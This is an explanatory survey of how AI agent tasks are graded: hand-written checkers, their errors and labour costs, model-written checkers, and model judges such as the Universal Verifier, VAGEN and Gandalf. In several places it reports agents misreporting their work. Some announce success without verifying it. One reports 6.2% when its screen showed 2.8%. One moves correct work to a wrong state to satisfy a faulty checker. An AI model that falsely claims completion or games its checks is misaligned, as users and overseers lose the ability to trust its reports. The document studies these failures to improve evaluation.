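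The criticism of all-or-nothing scoring seems fair. An agent that gets nearly everything right scores no higher than one that does nothing, which the benchmark's partial scores were supposed to prevent. A benchmark that averages 27 checkpoints per task can still include a few tasks with only one. The *OSWorld 2.0* paper also says that task 010 requires an exact final state or format, but it attributes failures on that task to agents that didn't verify their work.

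The reversed ranking is weaker evidence because strong agents sometimes make mistakes that weaker ones avoid, and because Shi and colleagues do not show that the leading model's checklist was correct.

Task 018 asks the agent to schedule a meeting by email and calendar. According to Shi and colleagues, an agent can score zero for a small difference in formatting or timing, or for scheduling the meeting through slightly different steps. Rejecting harmless formatting would be a false fail. Rejecting a timing difference is less clearly wrong, since a meeting that starts 15 minutes late may clash with another one. The article gives no example of a rejected attempt, so readers cannot tell which kind of difference led to a zero.

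XLANG Lab does not appear to have replied publicly. Snorkel AI published Yuan's talk the day after Scale's article, but Yuan does not discuss either task in it. Yuan did report that a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, had fully completed over 45% of the tasks, or about 49. The checkers for those tasks can therefore accept a complete attempt, but this result doesn't show how often they reject other correct ones. Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate for all 108 tasks.

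### How much labour would 10,000 tasks need?

Training a capable agent may require thousands of tasks, so the hours of work per task matter. The most useful figures come from OSWorld, for which Xie and colleagues estimate two hours per checker. The 400 hours of checks before release add about 1.1 hours for each of the 369 tasks.

The later repair probably took more labour than writing and checking the checkers in the first place, even if the people doing it worked only half time. Ten people working full time for two months, at 160 hours a month, would have spent 3,200 hours, which is 8.7 hours per task or nearly 11 per reported problem. Half-time work would halve each figure. Some of the hours went to cloud infrastructure and new test runs, so these figures overstate the time spent on the checkers alone.

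The table projects these rates to 10,000 tasks. It assumes that the hours per task stay the same and that a person works 1,920 hours a year. For upkeep, it assumes that 10% of the tasks need one repair each year, and that each repair takes as much work as OSWorld needed per reported problem. About 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on live websites, but nobody has measured how often such tasks break.

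| Work | Hours per task | Hours for 10,000 tasks | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and examining the checker | 2.0 | 20,000 | 10 |
| Checks before release | 1.1 | 11,000 | 6 |
| One large repair | 4.3–8.7 | 43,000–87,000 | 23–45 |
| Upkeep, each year | 0.5–1.1 | 5,000–11,000 | 3–6 |

Building and repairing the checkers would thus take roughly 40 to 60 person-years, not counting upkeep, inventing the tasks or preparing their files. Reusing checkers more than OSWorld did would reduce the work, but someone would still have to confirm each new task's instruction and expected result. Even after repair, about 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks would be invalid if serious errors remained at the rate Epoch AI found after OSWorld's repair.

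Longer tasks take far more work. Yu (2026), who supervised OSWorld 2.0, wrote that the project took more than 20 people and over a year. If 20 people each spent a quarter of their time on it for one year, that is 9,600 hours, or 89 hours per task. If they worked full time, it is 356 hours per task. These hours include designing the tasks, building the websites and running the experiments, so they are not comparable with the two hours for an OSWorld checker. Even at the lower rate, 10,000 such tasks would take about 460 person-years.

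### The cost of keeping a benchmark usable

A checker is mostly written once but needs upkeep for as long as people use the benchmark. Self-hosted websites reduce this work but don't eliminate it. *Web$hell* (2026), a paper on web access for agents, reports results on only 789 of WebArena-Verified's 812 tasks because the researchers could not download the Wikipedia files that the other 23 needed.

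The benchmark's software changes too. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026) page lists smaller website images and fixes for several known site problems. A later version renamed the answer fields `action` and `results` to `task_type` and `retrieved_data`, so developers may have to update agents that use the old format. The "Hard" subset had 137 tasks in El hattami and colleagues' abstract and now has 258, so two scores on "WebArena Verified Hard" may come from different sets of tasks.

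Version records make such changes easier to manage. ServiceNow gives each task a revision number and stores checksums, short codes that show whether the tasks or the checking code have changed. The OSWorld 2.0 maintainers go further and never edit a published release. They put corrections in a new release and treat scores as comparable only if they come from the same release.

This avoids the confusion over OSWorld's versions, but developers who want a comparable score must run their agents again. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in its best OSWorld 2.0 run, or $7,800 for all 108 tasks. At that price, one run of 10,000 tasks would cost over $700,000. Maintainers can avoid most of this expense if only a checker has changed, by regrading old attempts from recordings like WebArena-Verified's, but the agent has to attempt the task again if the instruction has changed.

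## Can a model write the checkers instead?

A graduate student needed about two hours to write and examine each OSWorld checker, while a coding model can write one for a few cents. The median cost per checker in *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) was 1.7 cents with DeepSeek's Flash model and 7.7 cents with its Pro model. Even at the higher price, 10,000 checkers would cost less than $800, though the saving is only useful if their verdicts are right.

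### Writing a checker before anyone has tried the task

Programmers usually run new code on examples and fix whatever fails. A model that writes a checker has no attempts to test it on, because no agent has tried the task yet. It works from the instruction and the starting state, often without a reference solution. An agent needs only one way to do the task, but the checker must accept every correct way and reject everything else.

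For the mug task, the model would get the instruction and a copy of the shop's database. The database might not show that the shop creates an order row before the customer pays. The model could find this out by placing a test order, but it might not place one.

Zhang and colleagues describe three difficulties with having a model write the checker. The evidence available at grading time differs from what the model sees while writing the checker. Some requirements come from company policy and are missing from the instruction. There are also no agent attempts to test the checker on. Their system, Veritas, has a separate remedy for each difficulty.

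### How Veritas writes a checker

Veritas adds three sets of instructions to an ordinary coding agent:

1. **Evidence.** The model first gets a list of what the checker will be able to read, such as the agent's messages and the database before and after the attempt. If the database can settle a requirement, it overrides anything the agent wrote. If nothing on the list can settle a requirement, the model leaves it unchecked.
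2. **Rules.** If the checker will see the agent's messages, the model searches a library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking, and uses only those that apply.
3. **Principles.** Nine short principles tell the model to judge results rather than methods, to fail attempts that do nothing or only claim success, and to use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong.

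A program then tests the checker. If the checker crashes or accepts something known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, the model gets one chance to rewrite it.

In one banking task, the agent must verify a customer's identity before handling a card application. Without these instructions, the same coding agent wrote a checker that accepted a conversation in which the customer gave her date of birth, even though the banking agent never recorded the verification. Veritas's checker required the database record and correctly failed the attempt.

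The rule library helped in an airline task, where a silver member wanted to use her full free baggage allowance. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, looked at old basic-economy bookings, found no bags on any, and wrote a checker that required zero bags. With the Veritas instructions, it found a rule linking the allowance to membership and correctly required one bag. But that rule came from another task in the same benchmark, so developers in a new field would first have to build their own library.

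### Agreement beyond chance

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the generated checkers agreed with official verdicts, leaving out verdicts that their audit had shown to be wrong. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}.$$

Here $a$ is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts agree, and $c$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the generated checker passes a share $v$ of the attempts and the official checker passes a share $w$, then $c = vw + (1-v)(1-w)$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

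The same formula can compare a checker with experts. In the invented audit of 200 attempts used earlier to define recall, the two agree on 168, so $a = 0.84$. The checker passes 36% of the attempts and the experts 40%, which gives $c = 0.36 \times 0.40 + 0.64 \times 0.60 = 0.528$ and a kappa of 0.66. A checker that marked every attempt as a failure would still agree with the experts on 60% of them, but its kappa would be 0.

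The table gives kappa on the four benchmarks where programs supply the official verdicts. A missing verdict counts as wrong. The last column shows the best of seven general-purpose coding agents, all running GLM-5.2, the same model as Veritas.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas | Best other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.787 | 0.726 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 0.465 | 0.387 |
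| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 0.548 | 0.474 |

Veritas's leads are small, and its lead on τ²-bench is less than the 0.083 difference between two identical runs of Claude Code there. The researchers designed Veritas using tasks from τ²-bench and SWE-bench, so the two lower rows are the fairer test. Veritas also beat each model maker's own coding agent on all four benchmarks with a Qwen model and a Gemini model, but with GPT-5.6 it lost to OpenAI's Codex on the three benchmarks with enough checkers to compare.

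The principles mattered most on τ²-bench. Without them, kappa fell from 0.787 to 0.250, below the 0.563 that the same coding agent scored with no added instructions. The model still had the evidence list and the rules, and used them to write more checks that rejected correct work.

### Why do generated checkers reject so much correct work?

On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, or about 15 of 33. They rejected 97% of the attempts that did nothing and 89% of the wrong attempts that the researchers made by cutting short or damaging correct work. Most of their errors were thus failing correct work, whereas the faults that Zhang and colleagues found in official checkers mostly let wrong work pass.

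*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in all 19 models tested on 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the generated checkers accepted 21% to 70% of correct attempts and rejected 79% to 96% of wrong ones. On tasks graded by the agent's interactions or the state it left behind, which most resemble web and desktop tasks, the checkers accepted an average of only 28% of correct attempts.

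In the detailed records for nine of the models, 88% to 96% of these false fails came from checkers that failed every attempt at their task, right or wrong. In separate runs with GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 checkers did this. The figures imply that the model's other checkers accepted at least 92% of correct attempts on average. An average recall of about two-thirds can therefore result from many good checkers and a large minority of useless ones. An agent trained with all of these checkers would get no reward on roughly a third of the tasks, however well it did them.

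A single mistaken condition can make a checker reject every correct attempt. In one shopping task, a checker had to identify three office items, but its keyword list left out headphones, so it counted only two and rejected all nine correct attempts. Another checker's list of allowed tools omitted one that only looks up a customer's disputes, so it rejected nine correct attempts that used that tool.

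The models had tested their checkers but still submitted faulty ones. Yin and colleagues examined 16 of these in detail. For eight, the model had tried only solutions that its mistaken condition allowed, so the tests could not expose the mistake. For the other eight, no test attempt meant to be correct had ever passed, and the model submitted the checker anyway.

Many such faults are easy to fix once someone can see a rejected attempt. Ning and colleagues examined 149 false fails from 22 checkers and attributed 109 to the way a value or identifier was written. A stronger model helped edit the checkers, which then accepted all 149 attempts. They also rejected all 18 available wrong attempts, one more than before, although four checkers had no wrong attempts to be tested on.

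Sometimes the model cannot work out the right answer from the task's data, so it has to guess the answer or write a checker that lets some wrong answers through. In a Terminal-Bench task about proteins, the agent must predict which positions in six sequences have an unnamed feature. The official checker contains the answer, which the model writing a new checker doesn't have. Qwen's coding agent guessed a rule from the training examples and wrote a checker that required the wrong answer. Veritas's checker tested only the format and whether each position held the right kind of amino acid. It accepted the reference solution, but it would apparently also accept the wrong answer that the other checker required.

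A model can still write faulty checks when it is given a correct solution. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave four coding agents a written specification and an example program, and asked for checks that would work on other programs too. No agent wrote checks that judged every test program correctly for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. The agents tended to copy details of the example that the specification left open, so their checks rejected other valid programs. When the example was replaced with one that broke the specification, the share of tasks with fully correct checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, even though the agents were told to follow the specification.

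### Does the checker still work when the data changes?

A developer can create many tasks from one instruction by changing the data it applies to, but the checker must then work out the new answer for each one. AgentProofBench tests this by changing the starting data while keeping the instruction and checker fixed. Its tasks use working copies of four services, including Slack, Box and the project tracker Linear.

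In one task about a community garden, the agent must, among other changes, assign "Plot B3 - Herbs" to Rashida "and keep its initial status". The plot's status was Active when the Pro model wrote its checkers, but Ning and colleagues then changed it to Dormant. One checker compared the final status with the current starting status, as the instruction requires. Another, by the same model, had "Active" hard-coded. The table shows both checkers' verdicts if the agent does everything else correctly.

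| Starting status | Final status | Correct? | Compares with the start | Has memorised "Active" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Active | Dormant | No | Fail | Fail |
| Dormant | Dormant | Yes | Pass | Fail |
| Dormant | Active | No | Fail | Pass |

With the original data, nobody could tell the two checkers apart from their verdicts. After the change, the second is wrong in both directions.

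Each model wrote two checkers for each of 48 tasks. Ning and colleagues tested the checkers on correct and wrong results, first with the original data and then with data that required a different outcome. They also replayed a decision that was right for the original data but wrong for the new data.

| | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No errors with the original data | 89 of 96 | 83 of 96 |
| Of these, no errors after the change | 83 of 89 | 80 of 83 |
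| All checkers: no errors after the change, including the replay | 82 of 96 | 79 of 96 |
| New checkers written for the changed data, same tests | 82 of 96 | 86 of 96 |

Most checkers still worked after the change. Writing new ones left Flash's total of error-free checkers the same and gave Pro seven more. These checkers also did much better than those in VerifierBench, perhaps because they could query the business data before and after each attempt, although the tasks and models also differ.

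Ning and colleagues then used Pro's checkers to decide when an agent's work was ready to deliver. They ran two agents on each of 22 tasks, which gave 44 pairings of a checker with an attempt. Each attempt resumed from two saved points, one after the agent's first round of changes and one at its natural end. If the checker rejected the work, the system told the agent only that its work had been rejected and let it continue up to twice. If the checker still rejected the result, the system withheld it.

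In 33 assignments, the checker had made no errors on the test results for that starting data, and 32 of these assignments led to correct delivery from both saved points. Of the 11 assignments whose checkers had made an error, only one led to correct delivery from both. Part of this link is automatic, because the checker decided what to deliver, but it still shows that a small set of test results can identify checkers that would cause trouble in use.

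Some faulty checkers led agents to spoil correct work. In one case, the agent had assigned issues to the current Backend team, but the checker looked for the team that had that name in the original data. After the checker rejected this, the agent moved two issues to the old team, and the checker passed the wrong result. The work was correct in 13 of the 17 cases where the system withheld it.

Agents delivered correct results from 42 of the 44 earlier saved points when the researchers told them to keep checking their work for two more rounds, compared with 33 when a generated checker was used instead. A checker that explained what was wrong might have helped more.

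### Why full marks for the reference answer prove little

Scale AI's model-written checkers had the opposite weakness and accepted bad work. Shi and colleagues used coding models to generate 603 checkers, all of which gave the reference answer full marks. The researchers then corrupted the most important number in each finished document from 38 office tasks, an error that would make the document useless. No checker failed a corrupted document. Twenty-five documents kept their perfect scores, and the other 13 lost between 0.4% and 10.7%.

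In those 13 tasks, one item in the checker detected the error, but the final score was a weighted average. If the key number carries 4% of the weight, a document with the wrong number still scores 96%. Shi and colleagues recommend hard gates, which fail the whole document if an essential fact is wrong. A gate would have fixed these 13 checkers but not the other 25, which did not detect the change.

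Scale's checkers may be lenient and Veritas's are often too strict, partly because of how the developers tested them. Testing that a checker accepts the reference document removes checkers that reject everything, but not those that accept too much. Scale did not report testing its checkers on correct documents that differed from the reference, so they could be too strict as well.

A checker that accepts only exact copies of the reference will still pass the reference, so a developer needs to test the checker with wrong attempts and with correct ones that differ from the reference.

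Some systems that generate training tasks already use wrong attempts. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes one for computer-use agents that keeps a checker $e$ only if

$$e(s_0) = 0, \qquad e(s^+) = 1, \qquad e(s_k^-) < 1 \text{ for every } k,$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state, $s^+$ a successful state and each $s_k^-$ a state made wrong on purpose. If a checker fails any of these tests, a model can repair it twice before the system discards the task.

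The first condition catches a checker that accepts everything. The third would catch the 25 Scale checkers that missed the corrupted number, but not the 13 that deducted only a few percent, because a score of 0.996 is still below 1. A checker that accepts only an exact copy of $s^+$ meets all three conditions, so these tests do little to prevent false fails. A model that misreads the instruction may also build that mistake into both the checker and the test states.

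Two other systems add safeguards against such shared mistakes. In *OS-Helix* (2026), a separate agent writes the checker after the instruction is final, so it cannot change the task to suit its checker. *OpenComputer* (2026) has strong agents attempt about 15 easy or moderate tasks for each application, then uses the results to repair the checkers. Repairs are not allowed to change the recorded attempt, the task or the expected outcome. The attempts can reveal correct routes that the model writing the checker never considered.

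### Letting a model draft and people check

The KNOWS benchmark combines generated drafts with human review. In its 110 tasks, an agent researches a topic on the live web and produces a Google document, spreadsheet or slide deck (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026, *The Hard Part Comes After Search*).

For each task, a person first makes a reference answer. Claude Code then gets the instruction, a library of ready-made checking functions and an example checker, and writes a draft. Gill and colleagues report that the draft "always contains mistakes or misses steps". A person corrects it until it works on the reference answer, and a reviewer requests further fixes. Finally, the team runs the checker on work by Comet, an AI browser, and looks for false passes and false fails. This step still turned up bugs, even though every checker was already fully correct on the reference answer.

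To test the finished checkers, an expert who had not worked on them judged 100 steps from several agents' work. The checkers agreed with the expert on 82 of them, with a kappa of 0.64. This kappa isn't directly comparable with Veritas's, which concerns whole attempts and official verdicts. A KNOWS task averages about 25 steps, so an error rate near 18% per step could make the strict success rate very unreliable, as with OSWorld 2.0's long checklists.

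Gill and colleagues estimate that even with the drafts, each task took 9 to 18 hours of expert work, including inventing the task and producing a correct example answer. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would take about 47 to 94 person-years. The researchers do not say how much time the drafts saved, but people still had to produce the example, find the drafts' mistakes and study what real agents did.

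## Can a model judge the attempt instead of a checker?

A model judge is an AI model that reads the instruction and the record of an attempt, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Because it decides after seeing what the agent did, it can accept correct results that a checker's author didn't anticipate before any agent tried the task. If an agent sends the blue mug to "12 Mill Ln", a judge can recognise the office address even though nobody listed that spelling. It can also accept a browser language that the agent changed with typed commands, or a photo named "Mount Huashan.jpg".

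A model judge usually relies on a record that the agent partly wrote, so it may accept the agent's account of what happened. It can also miss changes that never appeared on screen.

### Where judges stood in April 2025

AgentRewardBench, published by Lù and colleagues in April 2025, tested several model judges and found none with a precision above 70%, meaning that at least 30% of the attempts each judge accepted were wrong. The official checkers had a precision of about 84%. Given the share of correct attempts in the dataset, a judge with 70% precision was about six times as likely to accept a correct attempt as a wrong one, while the checkers were about 14 times as likely. A common error was to accept failed attempts because the agent claimed to have succeeded.

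Human standards vary too. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues later re-examined 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's reviewers had labelled as successes, and rejected eight. In one, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. By this stricter standard, the model judges of 2025 may have been even less precise than they seemed.

### How Microsoft's Universal Verifier works

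Rosset and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, described a much stricter judge for web tasks in April 2026. Their Universal Verifier first writes a list of criteria from the instruction alone. An early version wrote and scored the criteria in one step, and its criteria tended to suit whatever the agent had done.

The criteria must not require anything the user didn't ask for. One task was to find a concert in Nashville and then songs by its performers on Spotify. An older version of the criteria also required ticket information and links to the event and the songs, so an attempt scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those extras, the same attempt scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

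Each criterion is also scored separately, so the agent loses points for a mistake only once. In another task, the agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname, then look up his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

To check the agent's claims, the judge rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant few for each. It scores the criteria once from the agent's written record and again with the screenshots, which override what the agent wrote. This caught an agent that reported an improvement of 6.2% when the page on its screen showed 2.8%.

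The judge then gives two results. The outcome is a pass or fail that depends on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

$$\text{process score} = \frac{\text{points earned on the criteria that apply}}{\text{points available on the criteria that apply}}.$$

A criterion such as "report the price of a window seat" applies only if a suitable flight exists. The process score penalises failures the agent could have avoided, such as picking the wrong product or giving up after one try, but not a CAPTCHA, a login wall or an out-of-stock item.

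| What happened | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A CAPTCHA blocked the agent, which reported this and tried no alternative | Full credit | Fail |
| The agent got past a blocker by using another source and delivered the right result | Pass | Pass |
| The agent put an unrequested item in the basket | Loses points according to severity | Fail |
| The agent stopped before a purchase it had no permission to complete | Pass | Pass |
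| The agent stopped there although it had permission | Fail | Fail |

Benchmarks could reasonably differ on some of these rules. Emergence WebVoyager fails an agent that leaves the named website to find the answer elsewhere, while the Universal Verifier passes it if the result is right.

In one of Microsoft's examples, the user asks the agent to find a face wash "then buy it on Amazon", but the criterion requires the agent to go only as far as the final purchase step. By that rule, an agent told to order a blue mug could pass without ordering it, while a checker that looks for a paid order would fail the same attempt. Neither verdict would be a grading error, so the benchmark's instructions have to state whether an agent told to buy something may pay for it.

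### How often does the Universal Verifier agree with people?

Rosset and colleagues compared their judge with two earlier ones. The WebVoyager judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge selects the most relevant screenshots and reads them with the agent's actions, but ignores its final answer. The researchers tested all three judges on attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. Of these attempts, 140 were labelled at Microsoft and 106 by annotators working for Browserbase, which provides browsers for agents.

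| Judge and model | Microsoft: false-pass rate | Microsoft: recall | Browserbase: false-pass rate | Browserbase: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 76% | 60% | 88% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 56% | 28% | 82% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 67% | 40% | 88% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 43% | 26% | 71% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 68% | 8% | 69% |

The Universal Verifier accepts far fewer wrong attempts, but it rejects nearly a third of the correct ones. The 1% figure is probably optimistic because the verifier's developer repeatedly tested changes on those 140 attempts.

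The table's Browserbase figures use labels that annotators could revise after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. With these labels, the judge's kappa, its agreement with people beyond chance, is 0.58, about the same as between two annotators. With the labels they gave before seeing the verdict, its kappa is only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators, and its recall is 38%.

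Of the 34 outcome labels that changed, 31 went from success to failure, matching the judge's verdicts. Some of these were real corrections. In one task, the user wanted the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions, and an annotator accepted the agent's choice until the judge identified a cheaper one in the same results. But people may also defer to a detailed, convincing explanation. A fairer test would give the disputed attempts to new annotators, with arguments for both verdicts and no indication of which came from the judge.

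Rosset and colleagues attribute the low false-pass rate to the judge's design, because running the older judges on GPT-5.2 helped less. Their other tests suggest that the model matters too. When they ran the whole Universal Verifier on GPT-4o, it accepted 36% of the wrong attempts in the Microsoft set, only a little better than the WebVoyager judge's 45% on the same model. Its overall agreement with people was still much higher than the WebVoyager judge's.

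The choice of judge can change a benchmark's scores. On WebVoyager, an agent running on GPT-5 scored 90.6% with the benchmark's own judge but 71.0% with the Universal Verifier. Nobody labelled all the attempts by hand, so the true rate is unknown.

One expert developed the Universal Verifier in about three weeks, and it can grade any number of web tasks. But grading a typical attempt, with 47 screenshots and three criteria, takes about 65 model calls.

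### VAGEN: inspecting the machine

Screenshots may not show whether a desktop task succeeded. Cui and colleagues describe an agent that had to turn on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. It clicked the switch and then announced success, but the menu had closed before the screen showed whether the click had worked.

VAGEN, their judge, first has a model summarise what the agent saw and did. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and reasoning, which may be wrong. VAGEN then works through up to three stages, stopping when it has enough evidence:

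1. It reads the summary and the final screenshot.
2. It looks at earlier screenshots that seem relevant.
3. It inspects the machine by running commands or Python code, or by clicking through the same programs the agent used.

In the Do Not Disturb case, the screenshots were inconclusive. VAGEN opened the notification menu, found the switch still off, and confirmed this with commands before marking the attempt as failed.

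On OSWorld-Verified, VAGEN's verdicts matched the human labels on 92.9% of attempts by an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on 93.4% of those by the weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B. A judge given only the final screenshot matched the labels on 73.8% and 79.8% of attempts, respectively. Another judge, given the agent's actions and its last 15 screenshots, matched them on 84.7% and 85.3%.

Inspecting the machine takes time. VAGEN took an average of 17.4 steps to judge an attempt by the Claude agent, compared with an average of 28.5 steps for the attempt itself. It viewed about 12 screenshots per attempt, half as many as ProRe, an earlier judge that also inspects the machine. Without its inspection tools, VAGEN needed only 6.4 steps, but its agreement with the official checkers fell from 83.1% to 78.5%.

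VAGEN also has to run before anyone resets the machine. The Universal Verifier can regrade an old attempt from its screenshots, but VAGEN would need a saved copy of the whole machine. VAGEN could change the evidence it is inspecting. Cui and colleagues tested a read-only mode that relied mainly on instructions to the model and on a second model's review. They recommend running such judges with limited permissions.

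### Is VAGEN better than the checkers it would replace?

OSWorld-Verified's own checkers judged about 91% of the Claude agent's attempts correctly, so VAGEN's lead is only about two percentage points. But the two make different mistakes. The checkers wrongly failed 34 attempts and are not known to have wrongly passed any. VAGEN's published rates imply that it wrongly failed about 11 and wrongly passed about 14.

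Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with both the checkers and the human labels, so we can work out how VAGEN's verdicts overlap with the checkers'. VAGEN accepted nearly all of the 34 correct attempts that the checkers had rejected. The checkers had passed the 11 correct attempts that VAGEN wrongly rejected. The table uses these counts to estimate how a benchmark would perform if it combined VAGEN with the checkers.

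| Rule for passing one of the 361 attempts | False fails | False passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts | 34 | 0 | 91% |
| VAGEN accepts | 11 | 14 | 93% |
| Either accepts | about 0 | 14 | 96% |
| Both accept | 45 | 0 | 88% |

Using VAGEN to recheck the attempts that the checker failed therefore works better than using either alone. If people reviewed every attempt that the checker failed but VAGEN judged successful, they would have to look at about 48 attempts, or 13% of the total, and could remove most of the remaining errors.

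These estimates depend on the human labels, which kept the checker's verdict whenever the two reviewers disagreed. An appeal also wouldn't catch attempts that a checker wrongly passes, so on a benchmark with lenient checkers, such as τ²-bench, a judge would need to review the passes as well.

### Judges that change their minds

A finished checker usually gives the same result each time, but a model judge may not. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, uses one model judge for 500 tasks. The judge compares an agent's answer with a list of facts, and its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off. Zhang and colleagues tested it with answers whose correct verdicts they already knew.

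| What the judge received | What should happen | Tasks with the wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| The reference facts, word for word | Accept every fact | 25 |
| The same input twice | Same verdict | 72 |
| A correct paraphrase | Accept | 47 |
| Numbers 4% off | Accept | 100 |
| Numbers 6% off | Reject | 40 |

The changed verdicts occurred at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. They add noise to an agent's score. If the judge passes task $i$ with probability $q_i$, and its verdicts are independent, the expected number of tasks on which two runs differ is

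$$\sum_i 2q_i(1-q_i),$$

which is twice the variance of the number of tasks passed in one run. With 72 differences, the variance is about 36 and the standard deviation is 6 tasks, or 1.2 percentage points. An agent could therefore lose or gain a point or two without changing a word of its answers, if the judge is equally unstable on real ones.

A majority vote over several runs reduces random errors like these, but it won't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time, for example because it cannot see the evidence.

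Shi and colleagues found both kinds of fault in a judge they tested at Scale AI. It gave three different scores to identical files, and it credited documents for charts it could not see. More votes could steady the scores, but the judge would still need a way to view the charts.

### Does a judge accept too much or too little?

In November 2026, Dücker and colleagues studied judges that grade long lists of criteria. They counted over-acceptance, where a judge marks a criterion as met but people say it isn't, separately from over-rejection, the reverse. These errors are like false passes and false fails, but for single criteria rather than whole attempts.

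Two investment bankers independently labelled 2,464 criteria from 24 banking tasks, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the labels. A second, unpublished dataset had 396 criteria from personal tasks such as sending messages and managing a calendar. The table gives rates for three judges running on Gemini 3 Flash, calculated from the researchers' results.

| Judge | How it gets evidence | Banking: unmet criteria accepted | Banking: met criteria rejected | Personal: unmet criteria accepted | Personal: met criteria rejected |
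|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Chooses which files to open and which tools to run | 14% | 7% | 6% | 4% |
| Archipelago | Reads text extracted from changed files | 12% | 10% | 3% | 50% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Follows planned steps to find and read files | 36% | 10% | 21% | 19% |

Archipelago did almost as well as Gandalf, the researchers' own judge, on the banking documents, but on the personal tasks it rejected half of the criteria the agents had met. A likely reason is that a snapshot of files is poor evidence of whether an agent sent a message or booked an appointment.

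Changing the model inside the judge can also change which errors it makes. When Dücker and colleagues replaced Gandalf's Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1-Sol, over-acceptance on the banking tasks fell from 14% to 3%, while over-rejection rose from 7% to 16%. The overall accuracy measure hardly changed. The stricter version may be safer for training, because rewarding wrong work can do more damage than missing some correct work, but if used to score finished agents, it would mark more of their correct work as failed.

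Even Gandalf had trouble with some kinds of criteria. It misjudged 15.4% of those that required tracing a value between files and 16.1% of those about visual presentation, compared with 4.8% of those about whether a stated value was correct.

### What does judging cost?

Grading all 24 banking tasks once with Gandalf cost $9.81, or about 41 cents per attempt. AutoRubric, a judge that resends the agent's full record to the model for every criterion, cost $189 for a single task with GPT-5.4.

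Most of a hand-written checker's cost comes from writing it, while a judge costs money on every attempt. A checker that takes two hours to write at an assumed $50 an hour costs $100, which is what Gandalf would cost after grading about 245 attempts at the task. A benchmark that runs a few dozen agents would stay below that number, but reinforcement learning with 16 attempts per task would reach it after about 15 passes through the tasks. Repairs would raise the checker's cost, and a judge that grades fewer criteria than Gandalf's roughly 100 per task might cost less.

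### Using code for facts and a judge for the rest

A hybrid grader uses code to check facts that can be stated exactly and a model to judge results that need interpretation. For the blue mug, a program can confirm that the shop has one new paid order for one blue mug. The model then only has to judge whether "12 Mill Ln" is the office address. The model isn't given the agent's claim to have finished, so that claim cannot mislead it.

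WebArena's comparison of short answers and some OSWorld 2.0 checkpoints already use models for narrow questions like this. The MCP-Atlas results show why numerical comparisons should stay in code. A program can apply a 5% tolerance by checking that $|x-e| \le 0.05|e|$, where $x$ is the agent's number and $e$ the expected one, and it will always accept a 4% error and reject a 6% error.

Another design splits the requirements between a program and a model, as τ²-bench tasks can do. But Zhang and colleagues report that the model's judgments don't count towards the score in any of the airline and banking tasks they audited. This keeps the score repeatable, but it lets an agent pass 23 airline tasks by doing nothing. A model could fail such an agent by checking whether it told the customer that the rules forbid the request.

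When a hybrid grader can check a requirement against both the recorded state and the agent's words, it should rely on the state, as Veritas does, because an agent can easily write that it cancelled a booking when it didn't.

VAGEN and Gandalf instead put a model in charge of judging, and the model writes code when it needs a fact. They can handle a result that nobody planned for, but because the model chooses what to check, it may overlook something that a fixed program would always test.

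| Kind of task | Suitable grader | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, records and settings | Program, with a model for differences in wording | The stored data shows what changed |
| Calculations and values with a stated tolerance | Program | The rule is exact |
| Finding information on live websites | Model that checks the agent's answer against screenshots | The grader cannot query the site's database, and the pages change |
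| Desktop work with many valid routes | Program, with appeals to a model that can inspect the machine | The program's errors are mostly false fails |
| Reports, spreadsheets and slides | Model that opens the original files, with programs for essential figures | Quality needs interpretation, but a wrong key number should fail the work |

The last two kinds of task still need some human review. A judge that opens the original files can see a chart, but Gandalf's errors on visual presentation suggest it may still misjudge the chart's quality.
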